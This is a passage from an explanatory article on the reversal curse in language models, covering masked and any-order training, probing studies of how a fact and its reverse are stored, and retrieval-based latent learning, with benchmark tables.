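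Kitouni and colleagues offer an explanation that fits these exceptions. If training hides "Platforms" but leaves "Meta" visible, the model can predict the hidden word without using the person's name. The month of a birth date doesn't help the model predict the year, so for dates it has to use the name.

Hiding more of the text reduces this problem. If training hides each token independently, the chance that it hides all k tokens of an attribute is 0.15ᵏ at a fixed rate of 15%, and 1/(k + 1) when the rate varies evenly between 0 and 100%:

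| Tokens in the attribute | Fixed rate of 15% | Rate from 0 to 100% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 50% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 33% |
| 3 | 0.3% | 25% |
| 4 | 0.05% | 20% |

A model trained at a fixed masking rate is almost never trained to recall a long attribute with none of its tokens visible, which is what a question requires. This can't be the only difficulty, because when Kitouni and colleagues hid 85% of the tokens, which often hides a whole name, the model still gave birth dates from names only 4% of the time. They argue that a model trained at one fixed rate also performs badly when a question hides a different share of the text. Their any-order model, which was trained at every rate, scored 100%.

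The later successes of masked training mostly involve methods that avoid these problems. GLM hides whole stretches of text, and diffusion models vary the share of tokens they hide. Some successes with BERT are harder to explain, because it still learned with 15% of tokens hidden. Those tests used far fewer facts than the 100,000 biographies and started from a pretrained model, but no experiment has isolated which difference matters.

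### One fact or two entries

Coda-Forno and colleagues looked inside models that had learned to reverse facts. They used four benchmarks:

- Simple Reversal has 1,000 entities and 20 relations, each with an inverse. The training data state all the facts in both directions except for 200, which appear only forwards.
- Nonsense Entities has 100 comparisons between made-up words, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon".
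- Fictional Celebrity uses invented names and descriptions like those in the original reversal experiments.
- Semantic Structure is a hierarchy of 110 categories with nonsense names.

They compared ordinary next-token training with two forms of masking. In the first, a BERT-style model filled in blanks using the text on both sides. In the second, a next-token model received a copy of the passage with some words hidden and learned to write out the full passage. This trains it to recover a hidden name from the words around it without changing its attention mechanism.

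Next-token training scored near 0% in reverse. The two forms of masking did much better on three of the benchmarks, unless the researchers changed the training so that it never hid the source, meaning the entity that comes first in the forward fact:

| Benchmark | BERT-style masking | Next-token model with masked copies | Either method, source never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Reversal | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
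| Nonsense Entities | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Fictional Celebrity | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

They report that masking also beat next-token training on Semantic Structure. The two masking columns aren't a fair comparison, because on the language benchmarks the first used BERT-Large (340 million parameters) and the second used Google's Gemma 3 (4 billion).

The last column shows that seeing text on both sides isn't enough, because the model could attend to the source in every training example but didn't learn to produce it. The same thing happened in the forward direction when the researchers hid A and the relation but never B. The model repeatedly used B to predict A, yet it scored 0% when asked to complete "A > [blank]", a statement it had seen throughout training. If learning to go from B to A had created one fact that the model could read both ways, it should have been able to go from A to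 B.

On Simple Reversal, the model trained with BERT-style masking reversed facts reliably only when training sometimes hid the source and sometimes the target. The next-token model with masked copies had some success in every version that sometimes hid the source.

The successful models had learned which entity belongs in which place, not just that the two go together. After learning that femp are more dangerous than glon, they never completed "glon are more dangerous than" with "femp".

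For 20 facts, the researchers then compared the hidden state in the MLP layers from which the model produces B in the forward direction with the one from which it produces A in reverse. The two states were far apart, which the researchers read as a sign of two separate entries. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the two states have to lead to different answers and would differ even if the model had used one stored fact to compute both.

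The researchers also tested whether the model's states for a fact and its reverse differ in a consistent way. They subtracted the state for the reverse fact from the state for the forward fact, and trained a linear probe to tell this difference from the difference between two other facts. In the next-token model with masked copies, the probe couldn't distinguish reversals from pairs of unrelated facts. In the BERT-style model, it mainly confused reversals with pairs of facts about the same source. The paper's distance measurements suggest that the next-token model groups facts by subject more strongly, but its conclusion names the BERT-style model.

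Coda-Forno and colleagues acknowledge that their probe could miss a nonlinear connection between the two directions. It could also miss many linear ones. Suppose the model gets from a fact to its reverse by rotating its state by 90 degrees. The state (1, 0) becomes (0, 1), and subtracting the second from the first gives (1, −1). The same rotation turns (−1, 0) into (0, −1), and the difference is (−1, 1). These differences point in opposite directions, so a linear probe that raises its score for one lowers it for the other. The test can detect a fixed offset between a fact and its reverse, but it could miss the kind of matrix that Kim and colleagues found in models trained on family trees.

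Kitouni and colleagues projected their models' learned representations of entities onto two dimensions. In the next-token model, the entities that had never appeared in reverse during training formed disconnected groups. In the any-order model, trained and test entities seemed to form one pattern, repeated at a constant shift. But a two-dimensional projection can easily mislead, and the researchers didn't test whether the model used this pattern.

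The training experiments are therefore better evidence than the distances and probes that a model stores a fact as two entries. They change what the model is trained to predict and then test what it can produce. The earlier edits to LLaDA also changed a model directly, and they support the same conclusion because they took effect in one direction and barely at all in the other.

### Returning the original text to the prompt

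Retrieval finds the original text that states a fact and puts it in the prompt, where the model can read it in any direction. It doesn't change how the weights store the fact.

Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025), in *Latent learning*, connect this to old experiments on rats. Rats that explored a maze while neither hungry nor thirsty ignored the food and water there, but went straight to it when they later needed it. Psychologists call this latent learning, because the animal learns something it has no use for at the time. Lampinen and colleagues argue that training a language model mostly stores what helps with the training task, so training on "Plato taught Aristotle" teaches the model to answer whom Plato taught, but not who taught Aristotle. Memory of specific events may help animals fill this gap, and retrieval could do the same for a model.

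They tested this with what they call oracle retrieval. During both training and testing, they placed at least one relevant document in the prompt, usually along with irrelevant ones. This assumes the search never fails, so it measures what a model could do with the right text, not how easily a real system would find it.

On Simple Reversal, a model without retrieval scored close to zero on facts it had seen only forwards, although it could recall those facts and could reverse other facts when they were in its prompt. With retrieval, it did very well. Irrelevant documents and larger training batches didn't produce this improvement, so the gain came from the content of the relevant text.

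Another task used codebooks, each of which assigns an output symbol to each of 40 input symbols. The model learned the full definition of every codebook and practised encoding messages with it. For some codebooks, the practice messages left out certain symbols. The model could recite the definitions for these symbols, and could encode them when the definition was in its prompt, but it failed almost completely when it had to encode them from memory. Retrieval again solved most of the problem.

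Retrieval helped less in a hierarchy of categories, where the tests included reversals and simple logical inferences. When facts about similar categories gave strong hints, even the model without retrieval did fairly well. When the hints were weaker, retrieval had a clearer but still limited advantage. In a maze with 20 objects, agents had practised finding 15 and had only passed by the other five. Retrieval helped them find those five, but they still did much worse than with the practised objects.

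A model also has to learn to use what it retrieves. Some training documents for Simple Reversal stated a fact in both directions, which gave the model examples of reversal within one text. When Lampinen and colleagues removed these documents, accuracy with retrieval fell to about 12%. Removing similar examples from the codebooks task left accuracy there at about 6%.

Retrieval keeps the text outside the model's weights, so a fact doesn't need a second entry for the reverse direction. An ordinary text search can find Anya Briar Forger's biography from her birth date as easily as from her name, since the page contains both. However, the system has to keep the text and search it for every question.

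### Classes and comparisons

The reversal tests of these training methods check whether a model can produce a name, a description or another stored item. They don't check whether it can work out something new from a fact, such as whether a birth month is even. There is little reason to expect reversed text to help with that. Reversed text can help the model get from a set of Anya's attributes to her name, but the question about her birth month starts from her name, and the model could already recall October from that. It can't get from October to "even" without writing the month down. Masking gives it more practice at recalling the month, but none at working out whether the month is even.

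Two of the papers come closer to testing whether masking helps a model compute with stored facts. Lv and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on ordinary maths problems, then gave it the answer to a problem and asked for one of the original numbers. Their two-way attention raised accuracy from 5.3% to 6.5%. Kitouni and colleagues' any-order model found the right path through a small network every time, while next-token models chose between two paths at random. In both cases, however, the prompt contained all the information, so the tests don't show that masking helps a model compute with facts from its weights.

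The codebooks task is the closest to classification, because the model has to apply a stored rule instead of reciting it. Retrieval made it possible to apply the rule, and it should help with birth months for the same reason that written hints do. Comparing two people would require retrieving both biographies, and the model would still have to be able to make the comparison. Even with majors written out, the bioS model had to be trained on questions about tens of thousands of people before it could subtract one luckiness score from another.
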